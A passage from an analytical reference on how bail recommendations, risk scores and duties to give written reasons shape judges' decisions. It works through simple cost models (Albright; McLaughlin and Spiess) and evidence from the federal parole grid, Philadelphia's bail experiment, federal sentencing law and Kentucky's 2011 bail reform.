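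McKay notes that a mistake is visible only when the decision-maker chooses the lenient option. Suppose a hundred defendants each have a 20% chance of pretrial misconduct. If a judge releases them all, about twenty will miss court or get arrested, and each of their files will have the judge's name in it. If the judge jails them all, about eighty will be jailed needlessly, but no one can identify them.

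Statisticians can estimate how many of a court's detentions were needless, but their estimates come years later and don't identify individual defendants. This makes it hard to campaign against a judge over needless detentions, even if they account for 80% of the people in a jail.

### Albright's model

Albright turned this imbalance into a small model of a bail judge's choice. The judge picks either harsh bail, which requires money or keeps the person in jail outright, or lenient bail, which requires no money. Each has a cost to the judge. The model needs four quantities, given here with shorter symbols than Albright's:

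- *q* is the probability that a person given harsh bail stays in jail, for example because they can't pay.
- *J* is the cost to the judge of having that person in jail.
- *p* is the judge's estimate of the probability of pretrial misconduct if the person leaves without paying.
- *B* is the blame the judge suffers if that misconduct happens.

The judge's average loss is *q* × *J* from harsh bail and *p* × *B* from lenient bail. The judge chooses the smaller loss, and so sets harsh bail whenever the risk *p* is greater than the judge's threshold, *q* × *J* ÷ *B*.

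Suppose, using invented numbers, that harsh bail keeps half of defendants in jail (*q* = 0.5) and each detention costs the judge 2. Harsh bail then costs 0.5 × 2 = 1. If blame costs 5, lenient bail costs 5*p*, so the judge is harsh with anyone whose risk is above 20%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, because doubling them all leaves the threshold unchanged.

The model leaves *J* largely unexplained. Albright assumes that judges care only about their reputations and that nobody can tell whether a detention was necessary, so it isn't obvious why a judge would lose anything by detaining someone. But *J* must be above zero, because otherwise the judge would be harsh with everyone who posed any risk, and Kentucky's judges were already releasing about a third of defendants without money bail. Complaints about crowded jails could explain it, as could an ordinary conscience.

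Another assumption is that a judge who requires money bail gets no blame if the person pays, leaves and commits a crime, because the crime seems to confirm that the judge was right to be tough. One of Albright's examples is evidence against this. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal over *low* bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the amount was out of line with the person's risk assessment. Requiring money gave the prosecutor little protection when the amount looked too small. The model would need a third option, heavy bail, to capture this, but its main point about leniency would still hold.

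Albright contrasts two theories of what a recommendation does. In the first, it only gives the judge information about risk. Kentucky's judges could already hear each defendant's risk level before the 2011 law attached recommendations to the levels, so on this theory the law should have changed nothing. In the second, a recommendation to release lowers *B*, because if the person misses court, the judge can point to the legislature, which takes part of the blame. Albright mentions judges in New York City who routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

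If the recommendation lowers blame from 5 to 4, the threshold rises from 20% to 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. Judges should then become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants and treat high-risk defendants, who get no recommendation, as before. Albright's estimate that Kentucky's recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases fits the second theory better than the first.

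It doesn't show that blame was what changed. Suppose the judge feels no safer after the new law but takes it as an instruction from elected lawmakers, and so feels worse about jailing someone they wanted released. Then *B* stays at 5 and *J* rises from 2 to 2.5. The threshold is 0.5 × 2.5 ÷ 5, which is 25% again. A judge who feels shielded would make the same decisions as one who feels instructed, so researchers can't distinguish the two from bail records. Albright makes a safer claim in another summary of the research, writing only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

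### Adding the cost of a reason

Albright's model has no term for the work of giving a reason. This reference adds one, *k*, which Albright neither proposed nor estimated. It covers whatever the duty to explain adds to the burden of departing, however the case turns out: the time, the effort of putting the reason into words, and the risk that an appeal court objects to it. A judge can skip the reason, so *k* can't be larger than the burden the judge expects from skipping it. That burden may be close to zero where appeal courts supply the missing reason themselves, as in New York's registration cases.

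When the recommendation is to release, a judge who sets harsh bail bears *k*, the cost of explaining the departure. If a proper written reason costs the judge 0.25, harsh bail costs 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. With a blame of 4, the threshold is 1.25 ÷ 4, or 31.25%. If writing "flight risk" is enough, *k* might be 0.02, and the threshold is 1.02 ÷ 4, or 25.5%, close to the 25% it would be with no duty to explain.

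| What the policy recommends | Reason required for | *k* | Blame | Judge is harsh above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 5 | 20% |
| Release | Nothing | 0 | 4 | 25% |
| Release | Harsh bail, stock phrase accepted | 0.02 | 4 | 25.5% |
| Release | Harsh bail, proper reason | 0.25 | 4 | 31.25% |
| Detention | Nothing | 0 | 6 | 16.7% |
| Detention | Release, proper reason | 0.25 | 6 | 12.5% |

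Suppose Cole's judge thinks he has a 28% chance of missing court or getting arrested. With no recommendation, Cole has to pay for his release. He still has to pay if the judge receives a recommendation to release him but can reject it without explanation or with a stock phrase. He goes home without paying only if the judge would have to write a proper reason for rejecting the recommendation.

He also has to stay at 13 points. If he loses the recommendation because he lost his job, blame goes back up to 5, *k* drops to zero, and the threshold falls from 31.25% to 20%. A judge who thinks the job makes no difference and still puts the risk at 28% will then ask for money, because 28% is above the new threshold.

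### When the recommendation is to detain

In the last two rows of the table, the policy is reversed and recommends detention. (In practice this means bail that half of defendants can't pay, so harsh bail still costs the judge 1.) A judge who releases someone against this recommendation is more exposed to blame than a judge who never had one. Albright quotes a school therapist on what it would be like to overrule an algorithm that had rated someone high risk: "and you're just going to let them go?" If blame for a release that goes wrong rises to 6, that alone lowers the threshold to 16.7%.

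The duty to explain now applies to leniency. Releasing a person costs 6*p* + 0.25, which is less than 1 only if *p* is below 12.5%. A judge who would have released Cole at a risk of 28% under the other policy now jails people with half that risk. Only the direction of the recommendation has changed, since the judge's estimates and the work of writing a reason are the same under both policies.

North Carolina has adopted something close to this, without a risk score. After Zarutska's death the legislature passed Iryna's Law, which took effect in December 2025. It presumes that no conditions of release will be enough for anyone charged with a listed violent offence. Bromell explains that the charge alone triggers the presumption and the magistrate's default is to deny release. The North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 15A 534* requires written findings in "each and every order authorizing pretrial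 release" for these defendants, and for people with three or more convictions of some seriousness in the past ten years. A magistrate who refuses release makes no such order, so this duty doesn't apply.

The findings are hard to write because the law doesn't explain how to overcome the presumption. Bromell suggests that magistrates borrow a test from a neighbouring provision. The same law made it possible to suspend or remove a magistrate who leaves out a finding, though it is unclear whether the omission gives either side a remedy. Even with written findings, a magistrate can release these defendants only on a secured bond, one backed by money or property, with or without electronic house arrest.

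So releasing someone takes the magistrate effort and risks blame if the release goes badly, and the model therefore predicts more detention. In April 2026, North Carolina's jails held at least 22,543 people on average, the highest monthly figure since at least January 2024 (Crumpler 2026). Sheriffs attribute this partly to Iryna's Law, but also to population growth, slow courts and a shortage of mental health and drug treatment. The law also narrowed the kinds of release available and added the presumption, so the jail figures can't isolate the effect of the duty to write findings.

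### The recommendation as a default

In Albright's model, a recommendation to release protects the judge who follows it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation becomes a default, and a mistake made by departing from it hurts the decision-maker more than the same mistake made by following it.

In the model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe option, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as release. Needlessly jailing someone carries a loss of *c*₁, and a release that goes wrong carries a loss of *c*₂. Without a recommendation, the best rule is to jail anyone whose risk is above *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂). If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 4, the threshold is 20%.

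A recommendation to jail then affects the judge in two ways. It may reflect information the judge doesn't have, so a sensible judge should raise the estimate of risk accordingly. It also adds a cost, Δ, to a release that goes wrong. The threshold becomes *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ), and with Δ = 3 it falls to 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. The judge's estimate of risk already accounts for the algorithm's information, so the drop in the threshold is entirely over-reliance.

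McLaughlin and Spiess give two explanations for Δ. The first is institutional, since departures that end badly invite audits and outcry. The second comes from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people choosing under risk measure results against a reference point and feel a loss from that point more strongly than an equal gain. If the recommendation sets the reference point, a judge who departs from it and does worse than it would have done feels a loss, even if nobody is watching.

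The model also allows an extra cost for the opposite mistake, needlessly jailing someone against a recommendation to release. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this cost to be smaller, since no one sees how a jailed person would have behaved. Judges are therefore likely to be more reluctant to depart from a recommendation to detain than from a recommendation to release.

They prove that as Δ grows, judges follow recommendations at least as often, and usually more often, while the quality of decisions, measured by the original costs, stays the same or gets worse. In the extreme, a judge departs only when certain of being right. Otherwise the judge's own knowledge, which was the reason for having a judge, no longer affects the decision.

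The effect is strongest where cases are hard to predict. A judge who is sure a defendant will return to court isn't worried about making a mistake and can ignore Δ. Bail judges are rarely that sure, since even a good score leaves a lot of doubt about any one defendant.

McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none at all. For example, let the costs be 1 and 4 as before, and suppose a judge correctly puts the risk for each of 100 defendants at 15%. Without a recommendation, the judge releases them all, and the 15 who misbehave cost 15 × 4 = 60. Now suppose a machine tosses a coin and recommends jail for the whole group. The judge knows the coin is uninformative, so still puts the risk at 15%. But with Δ = 3, the threshold for jail is 12.5%, so the judge jails all 100. Of these, 85 would have behaved, so the cost is 85, compared with 60 without the recommendation.

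They propose recommending jail less often than a pure prediction would suggest, and making no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure, so that the judge decides borderline cases without a default. Kentucky's law instead made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and made recommendations right up to the cut-off.

The judge bears blame and Δ only if something goes wrong, but a duty to write a reason adds the same cost however the case ends. McLaughlin and Spiess consider flat costs like this in an extension of their model, and find that such costs can make people follow a recommendation they are certain is wrong. In the reversed example above, a flat cost *k* of 1 would be enough. Release would then cost 6*p* + 1, which is never below 1, so the judge would jail even a person who was sure to come back. Filling in a real form would be much less burdensome than that, but a smaller *k*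 would still lead the judge to jail defendants whose release the judge favours only slightly.

### Which departures survive

None of this means that departures should carry no burden. The result that over-reliance makes decisions worse rests on the assumption that the judge and the designer of the policy weigh mistakes in the same way. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if they don't, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions, and lopsided blame is a good reason to think that they don't. The judge feels little of the harm that even a few days in jail can do. McKay lists lost jobs, suffering for families, and a greater likelihood of pleading guilty.

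Suppose the public would give a detention a weight of 3, the judge gives it only 2, and the right weight for misconduct is 5. The right threshold for detention is then 0.5 × 3 ÷ 5, or 30%, and the judge's own threshold of 20% is too harsh. If the recommendation is to release and the judge must write a proper reason for departing from it, the threshold rises to 31.25%, which is much closer to the right one. If the recommendation is to detain, the same duty lowers the threshold to 12.5% and makes the existing bias worse. Judges already have reasons of their own to be harsh, so a duty to explain can correct them only when it applies to harsh decisions.

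How many people judges release is a separate question from whether they still make the right departures. A judge departs when the perceived gain from departing is larger than *k*, so *k* removes the departures that the judge cares about least. If judges feel most strongly in the cases where they are right, a modest *k* is a good filter, because it removes departures made on a whim and leaves the ones that matter.

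Some evidence supports this. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that it would change people's minds only where they were unsure. People using it did better than people without help, and better than the best algorithm on its own. For that to work, their confidence must have contained some information. But the workers were imaginary, and the participants, unlike judges, did not risk press coverage of their decisions.

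Other findings are less encouraging. *Discretion in the Loop* also cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. The minority who did better seemed less prone to overreact to highly salient events, such as a recent shocking case, which can make a judge feel certain.

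The filter is also flawed because *k* varies with the reason. Suppose the county that recommends detention has a rule that accepts stock phrases. One judge has noticed a dozen small signs in the way Cole talks about his case, and correctly puts his risk at 14%. Releasing him carries 6 × 0.14 = 0.84 in expected blame, less than the 1 for harsh bail, so without a departure rule the judge would release him. But explaining those signs in a paragraph adds 0.25, which brings the total to 1.09, so Cole stays in jail.

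Another judge likes a well-spoken defendant who owns a shop, and estimates the risk at 5% when it is really 35%. The expected blame appears to be 0.30. The effort of writing "strong community ties" is 0.02, so the judge releases the defendant. The rule has prevented a good departure and allowed a bad one, because the second judge was more confident and had a reason that was easier to write.

There is a case for discouraging judges from acting on impressions they can't put into words. Some of these impressions are prejudice, and a judge who would have to write "I didn't like the look of him" may reconsider. A defendant also can't answer an impression that the judge never states. Having to give written reasons works best on a judge who is unaware of the prejudice or too honest to disguise it, since any other judge can write "flight risk" instead.

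The same goes for effort. Each departure has a cost of 0.25 for a conscientious judge who reads the duty as requiring a real explanation, but only 0.02 for a careless colleague. When the recommendation is to release, the first judge requires money bail only if the risk exceeds 31.25%, and the second if it exceeds 25.5%, though they started with the same threshold. Unless someone checks the reasons, the duty restrains careful judges far more than careless ones.

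## What earlier guidelines with mandatory reasons did

The requirement to follow a table or state a reason for departing from it is older than any of the rules described so far. The United States Board of Parole, which decided when to release federal prisoners early, tried it in one region from October 1972 and extended it to all its release decisions at the end of 1973. Philadelphia tested a version on its bail judges in 1981, and Congress put another into federal sentencing law in 1984. Researchers studied all three, but they measured whether decisions were consistent much more often than whether they were right.

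### The parole grid

The parole table came out of a three-year study of the board's own decisions, which Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues summarised in *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*. The table was meant to record what the board already took into account and how long prisoners of each kind usually served, so that a panel could see the norm before deciding whether to depart from it.

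*Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975) describes the resulting grid, which had six levels of offence severity on one side and four bands of the Salient Factor Score on the other. This risk score ran from 0 to 11, with higher scores meaning lower risk. To build it, the board's researchers followed 2,483 people for two years after their release in 1970. They used 902 of them to choose nine predictive facts from more than sixty, and the other 1,581 to test the choice. A person counted as a success if they received no new sentence of 60 days or more and did not return to prison for breaking parole. In the test group, 55% of people in the lowest-scoring band succeeded, compared with 91% in the highest.

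Each cell of the grid gave a range of months to serve, assuming good behaviour in prison. A car thief in the best band could expect 12 to 16 months, and an extortionist in the worst band 55 to 65. A panel could depart from the norm in three ways, each of which required a reason. It could rate the offence as more or less serious than the examples in the grid, override the score with its own view of the prisoner's risk, or set a release date outside the range.

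The board gave each prisoner it refused a written notice within fifteen working days. The notice listed the severity rating, the points for each of the nine items and the range, so the prisoner could spot an item scored wrongly. In one of Hoffman's sample notices, a prisoner with several car thefts has served 25 months, and the range is 26 to 32 months. The panel goes above the range because the thefts were part of a large criminal conspiracy and the prisoner has two recent, serious disciplinary offences. One federal court said that a prisoner who got such a notice "could hardly ask for a more objective and informative evaluation".

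The sample notice for a forger whose case stayed within the range reveals much less about the panel's thinking. It gives the score and the range, then says only that the panel considered everything and found that a departure "is not warranted". The rule made panels explain departures, but a stock sentence was enough when they stayed within the range. A forger who had argued for early release because of a sick child, for example, would not learn why the argument failed.

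### How often panels left the grid

In the first half of 1975 the board held 5,993 initial hearings, and panels went outside the range in 16.2% of them. They were about as likely to go below it (8.7%) as above it (7.5%). In some of the remaining 83.8%, the panel had no real choice because the court's sentence ended before the range began or set a minimum beyond it. Hoffman counts these cases as following the guidelines, so panels with a free choice departed somewhat more often than 16.2% of the time.

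The rate hardly changed under the board's successor, the US Parole Commission, which allowed departures only for "good cause" and with specific written reasons. Two of its researchers, Beck and Hoffman, report in *Federal Probation* (1985) that between 83% and 86% of initial decisions in fiscal years 1980 to 1982 were within the guideline range or fell outside it only because the sentence required it.

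The ranges came from what the board had customarily done, so a panel that never looked at the grid would still have landed inside it quite often. Nobody recorded how often, so these figures don't show how far panels were obeying the grid.

Adherence rates can also miss departures made earlier, in the scoring. A panel that wants to hold a prisoner longer can write a reason for going above the range, or rate the offence one level higher and follow the new range. The rule required a reason for an unusual rating too, but many offences could plausibly be rated at either of two levels. To check the ranges, Beck and Hoffman had research staff rescore 100 hearings from 1982 without seeing the panels' answers. The staff disagreed with the panel about the range in 14 cases, because of mistakes, poor files or unclear rules. In three of these, the correct range clearly pointed to a significantly different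 decision.

None of this shows that panels distorted the scores on purpose. But the examiners were trained and had a detailed manual, and one in seven of their ranges was still wrong or arguable. A bail officer with only a phone and a few minutes is unlikely to do better.

### The Philadelphia experiment

Philadelphia had the comparison that the parole studies lacked. Goldkamp and Gottfredson worked with the city's municipal judges to build a bail grid of 75 cells, with 15 levels of charge and five risk groups (*Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*, 1984). Depending on the cell, the suggested decision was release without money bail, a range of money bail, or either release or a low amount. The designers based the ranges on what the judges had set for similar defendants in the past, then adjusted them for how often such defendants had missed court, been arrested again or stayed in jail.

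The researchers drew 16 of the court's 22 judges at random. Eight got the grid and eight went on as before. Assigning defendants at random instead would have required the same judge to use the grid in some cases and ignore it in others. From January 1981 to March 1982 the researchers collected 120 cases per judge, 20 in each of six classes of charge. Minor and serious charges therefore count equally in the results, so the results don't describe the court's ordinary caseload.

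A judge who departed from the guidelines was supposed to tick a reason on the form or write one in. The printed choices included a high probability of conviction, the defendant's demeanour in court and the presence of a sponsor at the hearing. Judges gave a reason in only 65% of departures. One judge omitted it 9% of the time and another 65% of the time. The guidelines were voluntary, and a bail order was valid even if the judge left the space blank.

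Judges often explained departures by citing factors the grid already took into account. In 57 of the 128 departures with a reason, the judge cited the defendant's criminal record, charges or history of court appearances. Goldkamp and Gottfredson suggest that some judges may not have understood the grid. Others may have understood it but thought it too blunt, since a defendant who had missed court three times got the same points as one who had missed it twenty times. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in its 2026 registration cases.

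Despite the missing and repetitive reasons, the two groups of judges decided quite differently:

| | Judges with the grid | Judges without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision within the suggested range | 76% | 57% |
| Harsher than suggested | 13.6% | 29.3% |
| More lenient than suggested | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| Released without money bail | 44% | 44% |
| Median money bail, where set | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| In jail for more than a day | 27% | 27% |
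| Spread of the middle half of bail amounts, most serious felonies | $3,650 | $9,350 |

An adherence rate can be misleading by itself. Judges who had never seen the grid made decisions that matched it 57% of the time, so the grid accounts for about 19 points of the 76% adherence rate and custom for the rest.

One judge with the grid misunderstood the instructions and decided each case before looking up the range to see whether the decision was a departure. This judge's decisions matched the grid 59% of the time, almost the same as those of the judges without it. The researchers left these cases out of the table. Including them would lower the figure for the grid judges from 76% to about 74%. This is only one judge, but the result suggests that a recommendation doesn't have much effect unless judges see it before deciding.

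Most of the departures that disappeared were harsh ones. Harsh departures fell by more than half, while lenient departures fell by about a fifth. Even so, the grid judges and the other judges kept the same share of people in jail. The grid judges required no money from more of the people charged with misdemeanours, but from fewer of those charged with felonies. For second-degree felonies, they released 18% without requiring money, against 30% for the other judges. They set lower amounts when they did ask for money, but many poor defendants couldn't pay those either. In Philadelphia, a defendant with bail of $1,000 or less had to find a deposit of $100 at most. About 35% of the people the grid judges kept in jail had bail that low, compared with 22% of those the other judges kept in jail.

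The gain in consistency is clearer. For the most serious felonies, the middle half of bail amounts spanned $3,650 under the grid and $9,350 without it. For the two lesser classes of felony, the range was about half as wide under the grid, and for misdemeanours it hardly differed. Goldkamp and Gottfredson (1985) conclude in *Policy Guidelines for Bail* that the guidelines produced fairer decisions, which is true if fairness means giving similar defendants similar bail.

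Joseph Glancey, the court's president judge, wrote in a foreword to the 1984 report that guidelines made bail more consistent while keeping "a firm grip" on misconduct among released defendants. Glancey had sponsored the project, and his claim about misconduct is that the grid did no harm. It isn't evidence that judges using the grid were better at predicting which defendants could safely be released. The court adopted guidelines for all its judges in spring 1982.

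The experiment also had only 16 judges, despite covering nearly two thousand cases, and judges differ a lot. Agreement with the grid ranged from 64% to 91% among the seven who used it as intended. The experiment also tested several measures together: a grid, a risk group for each defendant, a request for reasons, meetings between the judges and their president judge, and visits from the researchers. Because *k* was probably close to zero for judges who skipped the reason, it would be wrong to attribute all 19 points to the duty to explain, and the design doesn't show whether any of them came from it.

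### Federal sentencing, with changing scrutiny

Federal sentencing shows more clearly what the duty itself does, because the duty stayed in place while appeal courts' attention to it rose and fell. Before the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, differences in judges' sentencing philosophies were the main source of unjustified disparity, according to Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback. The act created a commission to write guidelines, which give a sentence range in months based on the offence and the criminal record. Many judges hated the idea. *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines* notes that more than a hundred district courts struck the act down before the Supreme Court upheld it in 1989.

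Under section 3553(c) of Title 18 of the US Code, a federal judge must state reasons in open court for every sentence, and a specific reason for any sentence outside the guideline range. Since 2003 the judge has also had to put that specific reason in writing. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may say little when applying the guidelines to a typical case, but should normally explain why they rejected any serious argument for a different sentence. The forger in Hoffman's sample notice would have had a stronger claim to an explanation under this rule.

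What a weak reason could cost a judge changed four times:

- In *Koon* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer to a trial judge's departure unless the judge had abused their discretion.
- In the PROTECT Act (2003), Congress told them to decide afresh whether a departure was justified.
- In *Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory and told appeal courts to ask whether a sentence was reasonable.
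- In *Gall* (2007), it returned to deference for all sentences, though it said that a large departure needs a stronger justification than a small one.

*Do Standards of Review Matter?* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2011) used these changes to test whether the prospect of reversal restrains judges. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents give shorter sentences on average than those appointed by Republicans. This difference grew when review became less strict, as one would expect if strict review holds both groups closer to the guidelines.

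Judges appointed before the guidelines existed were more likely to depart from them and gave shorter sentences than judges appointed later, but the gap did not change significantly with how closely appeal courts reviewed sentences. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review restrains judges more if they respect the rules it enforces. In the earlier model, this would mean that *k* depends on the judge as well as the rule.

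The effects of *Booker* are the hardest of the four changes to isolate, because it ended the guidelines' binding force and changed how appeal courts reviewed sentences at the same time. A wider gap between judges shows that they had more freedom, but not whether they used it well. Still, the study is good evidence that a duty to give reasons constrains judges more when someone who can reverse the decision reads those reasons. Gertner (2021), in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review*, argues that appeal courts have largely given up that role since *Booker*. Bail orders are even harder to police by appeal, since many last only weeks.

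The evidence on race is less settled. In a second paper, from 2012, Fischman and Schanzenbach found that racial disparities shrank or hardly changed when the guidelines became less binding, and attributed much of the later increase to mandatory minimum sentences. Yang's *Free at Last?* reports that Black defendants receive sentences five months longer than those of white defendants with similar offences and backgrounds, and concludes that disparities grew after *Booker*. At state level, *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* links even voluntary guidelines to smaller racial disparities and smaller differences between judges. But disparities can persist under guidelines. Bushway and Piehl's *Judging Judicial Discretion* found that African Americans in Maryland received sentences 20% longer than whites did, after accounting for the guidelines' recommendations.

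After *Booker*, a judge could leave the guideline range either through a departure recognised in the guidelines manual or through a "variance" based on the broader purposes of sentencing listed in the statute. Sentencing Commission amendments that took effect in November 2025 removed departures as a separate step and kept only a few of the official grounds, such as the reduction for defendants who help prosecutors. Judges who go outside the range must still give a specific reason under section 3553(c), but the reason no longer has to fit a category in the manual.

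### What arithmetic errors revealed

A sentence close to the recommendation may mean that the judge followed the guidelines, or that the judge would have chosen a similar sentence anyway. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, separated the two in Maryland, where the guidelines are advisory, by using mistakes people made when working out the recommendations on worksheets. They found calculation errors in 10% of the recommended sentences.

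Suppose two people commit the same burglary and have the same record, and the correct recommendation for both is one to three years. On one worksheet somebody adds wrongly and writes two to five. If the judge gives that person a longer sentence, the crime and the record can't explain it, because only the number on the form is different. (The comparison works only if errors are accidental. They may be more common in complicated cases, so a fair comparison has to allow for that.)

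According to Albright's summary of the results, recommendations that were wrongly high or low did affect sentences. But Bushway and colleagues found no evidence of a direct effect for property offences, which judges see all the time. Recommendations, whether right or wrong, had more influence for crimes that were rarer and more complicated to sentence. There were also tentative signs that parole boards later cancelled out some of the remaining effect.

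Philadelphia's results fit this pattern even though its bail judges had plenty of experience, because those judges had not agreed about money bail. Where the grid suggested release without money, judges without it already matched its suggestion 71% of the time, and the grid raised this to 84%. Where it suggested money bail, agreement rose from 38% to 65%. A recommendation apparently has the most influence where judges have no settled practice, and McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts the same for cases that are hard to decide.

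The Maryland finding is a reason to worry about mistakes in risk scores. A judge who follows a correct recommendation in an unfamiliar case will probably follow a wrong one too. The duty to explain makes this slightly worse, because only a judge who suspects an error and departs from the recommendation has to write a reason.

### Punishment and prediction

Unlike a risk score, a sentencing range partly reflects desert, meaning how much punishment a person deserves for what they did, as did the severity side of the parole grid. Like the New York board that refused Yvette Green, the panel that held the car thief longer because of the conspiracy was objecting to the crime and not to the score.

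That argument doesn't apply to bail, because the defendant hasn't been convicted. Philadelphia's judges still included the charge in their grid, on the grounds that releasing the wrong person matters more if the charge is rape than if it is running an illegal lottery, even when the accused rapist is less likely to cause trouble. Modern bail grids that combine risk scores with charges rest on the same kind of judgement about how serious a mistake would be. A judge who departs from such a grid may disagree with that judgement or with the prediction, and a useful reason would make clear which.

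The closest precedent for a departure from a risk score is therefore the parole panel's power to override the Salient Factor Score. Panels used it in both directions, writing that a prisoner was a better or worse risk than the score indicated. Researchers can check such a claim by tracking prisoners after release, but this would not show whether a conspiracy to steal cars deserved the extra months.

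## Kentucky's 2011 bail law

Philadelphia's experiment involved 16 judges. Thirty years later, on 8 June 2011, Kentucky's House Bill 463 changed the rules for every bail judge in the state by introducing a recommendation of release for low- and moderate-risk defendants only. Researchers can therefore compare the same courts before and after the change, and defendants who had a recommendation with defendants who didn't.

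Megan Stevenson studied the law in 2018, and Alex Albright did in 2019 and 2025. They agree that judges became more lenient. It is much less clear which part of the law caused this, or whether a duty to explain contributed.

### What a judge had to do to depart

The bail statute contains less of a departure rule than one might expect. *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), in the Kentucky Revised Statutes, required the judge to consider whether the defendant was a flight risk, unlikely to appear for trial, or likely to be a danger to the public. If the risk was low or moderate, it provided that the court "shall" release the defendant without money bail.

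The section didn't mention a checklist or a score. As worded, it tied the order to release to the judge's own finding of how risky the defendant was. Suppose an officer reports that Cole is a moderate risk, but the judge hears the police account and thinks Cole is very likely to run. The judge can require money bail without defying the statute, because the judge doesn't consider Cole a moderate risk.

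The section did require a judge to document the reasons in a written order when keeping someone in jail by refusing them credit towards bail. A defendant who couldn't pay bail earned a credit of $100 for each day in jail. At that rate, Cole would pay off bail of $500 in five days and go home. The credit wasn't available to people convicted of certain sexual or violent offences, or to anyone the judge found to be a flight risk or a danger to others.

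Albright's example of a reason given over the phone, "flight risk", is also the statute's ground for refusing the credit. A judge who gives this reason is repeating the legal test without explaining why the defendant meets it.

Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), which took effect on the same day, came closer to a true departure rule. It covered drug offences for which a conviction may lead to "presumptive probation", where probation is the expected sentence. The judge had to release these defendants without money bail unless they were a flight risk or a danger, and had to give written reasons for refusing. This duty depended on the charge, so it also applied to high-risk defendants.

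These differences may explain why accounts of the law disagree. Some describe judges documenting their departures in writing, Albright describes a few spoken words, and Stevenson stresses that the law left judges' discretion untouched. Each account fits part of the law. Judges had to record in writing a refusal of the credit, or of release in the drug cases, but in an ordinary case the statute let them reject the checklist's result without writing anything. Any general duty to record reasons would have had to come from the courts' own orders or pretrial officers' practice.

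The duty to consider the score is also hard to find in the 2011 section. By 2014 the Kentucky Revised Statutes required judges to consider the pretrial risk assessment, and Albright treats that duty as part of the June 2011 change. House Bill 463 had about 150 pages and 110 sections, so the duty may have been elsewhere in the bill.

In 2015 a bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have required judges who refused release in the drug cases to give reasons "specific to the defendant" and to have clear and convincing evidence of the risk. The drafters presumably thought that judges were giving written reasons that could have applied to any defendant. The proposed wording never became part of the bail statute. The 2025 text on FindLaw still requires only "the reasons", and only when a judge refuses the credit.

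Kentucky's bail calls left judges little time to explain their decisions at length. The state has used the phone for these decisions since 1976 because people in some areas live far apart. In 2019 Albright listened to eight sample calls on the pretrial agency's website. The pretrial officer gave the judge the defendant's name, age and risk information, the charges, and a description of the incident quoted from the police report. No prosecutor had reviewed the charges, because police in Kentucky have full authority to file them. The judge then decided within a few minutes. The state's data don't record the conversations, so researchers can see that a judge departed from a recommendation but not what the judge told the officer.

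### How much judges changed

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million Kentucky cases. After the law took effect, non-financial release rose at every risk level, but by very different amounts:

| Risk level | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 57% | +22 points |
| Moderate | 15% | 31% | +16 points |
| High | 5% | 7% | +2 points |

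The high-risk group, which had no recommendation, barely changed, so the recommendation, or something that came with it, probably mattered. But after the law, judges still departed from the recommendation for 43% of low-risk and 69% of moderate-risk defendants, which makes it a weak default for the moderate-risk group.

Stevenson found that non-financial release rose by 13 points across all cases. This is a little puzzling, since it is less than the rise for either of the two lower groups, which made up 90% of Albright's cases. Stevenson's figure probably covers a wider set of defendants or a different period.

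The 13-point change in judges' bail orders raised the share of defendants released within three days by only 4 points. Many of those who no longer had to pay would evidently have been released quickly anyway. Some would have found the money, and others would have had another chance at release, because a Kentucky pretrial officer tells the court when a defendant hasn't paid within 24 hours, and the judge can then change the bail.

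Missed court dates rose by about 3 points. The newly released defendants are unlikely to account for all of this rise, because there were too few of them. If both figures are shares of all defendants, four more people in every hundred were released within three days and three more missed court, so three of those four would have had to miss court to explain the whole rise. A more natural explanation is that some people who would once have paid for their release now had no money to lose by staying away. Changes in policing may have contributed too. House Bill 463 required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which would have changed the mix of people who reached a bail judge.

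In that case, the rise in missed hearings would come mostly from giving up money bail, not from errors in the checklist's selections. Whether giving up money bail was worthwhile depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with a few days in jail or the loss of a family's savings.

### The return to old habits

Stevenson found that more than half of the increase in non-financial release had disappeared by January 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told the same outlet that judges were overriding the tool's findings.

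Neither comment explains why. Judges may have been cautious about a new law at first and relaxed when they found that those who ignored it faced no consequences. Or the legislature's recommendation may have protected them from blame less than they had hoped when a released defendant got into trouble. The tool also changed in July 2013, when Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA, so the defendants classed as moderate risk in 2016 differed somewhat from those classed that way in 2012.

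The decline also limits what one can conclude from Albright's 2025 paper. Its data stop in June 2013, so the paper measures the recommendation's effect only within its first two years, and judges may treat a recommendation quite differently once they are used to it.

### Counties and race

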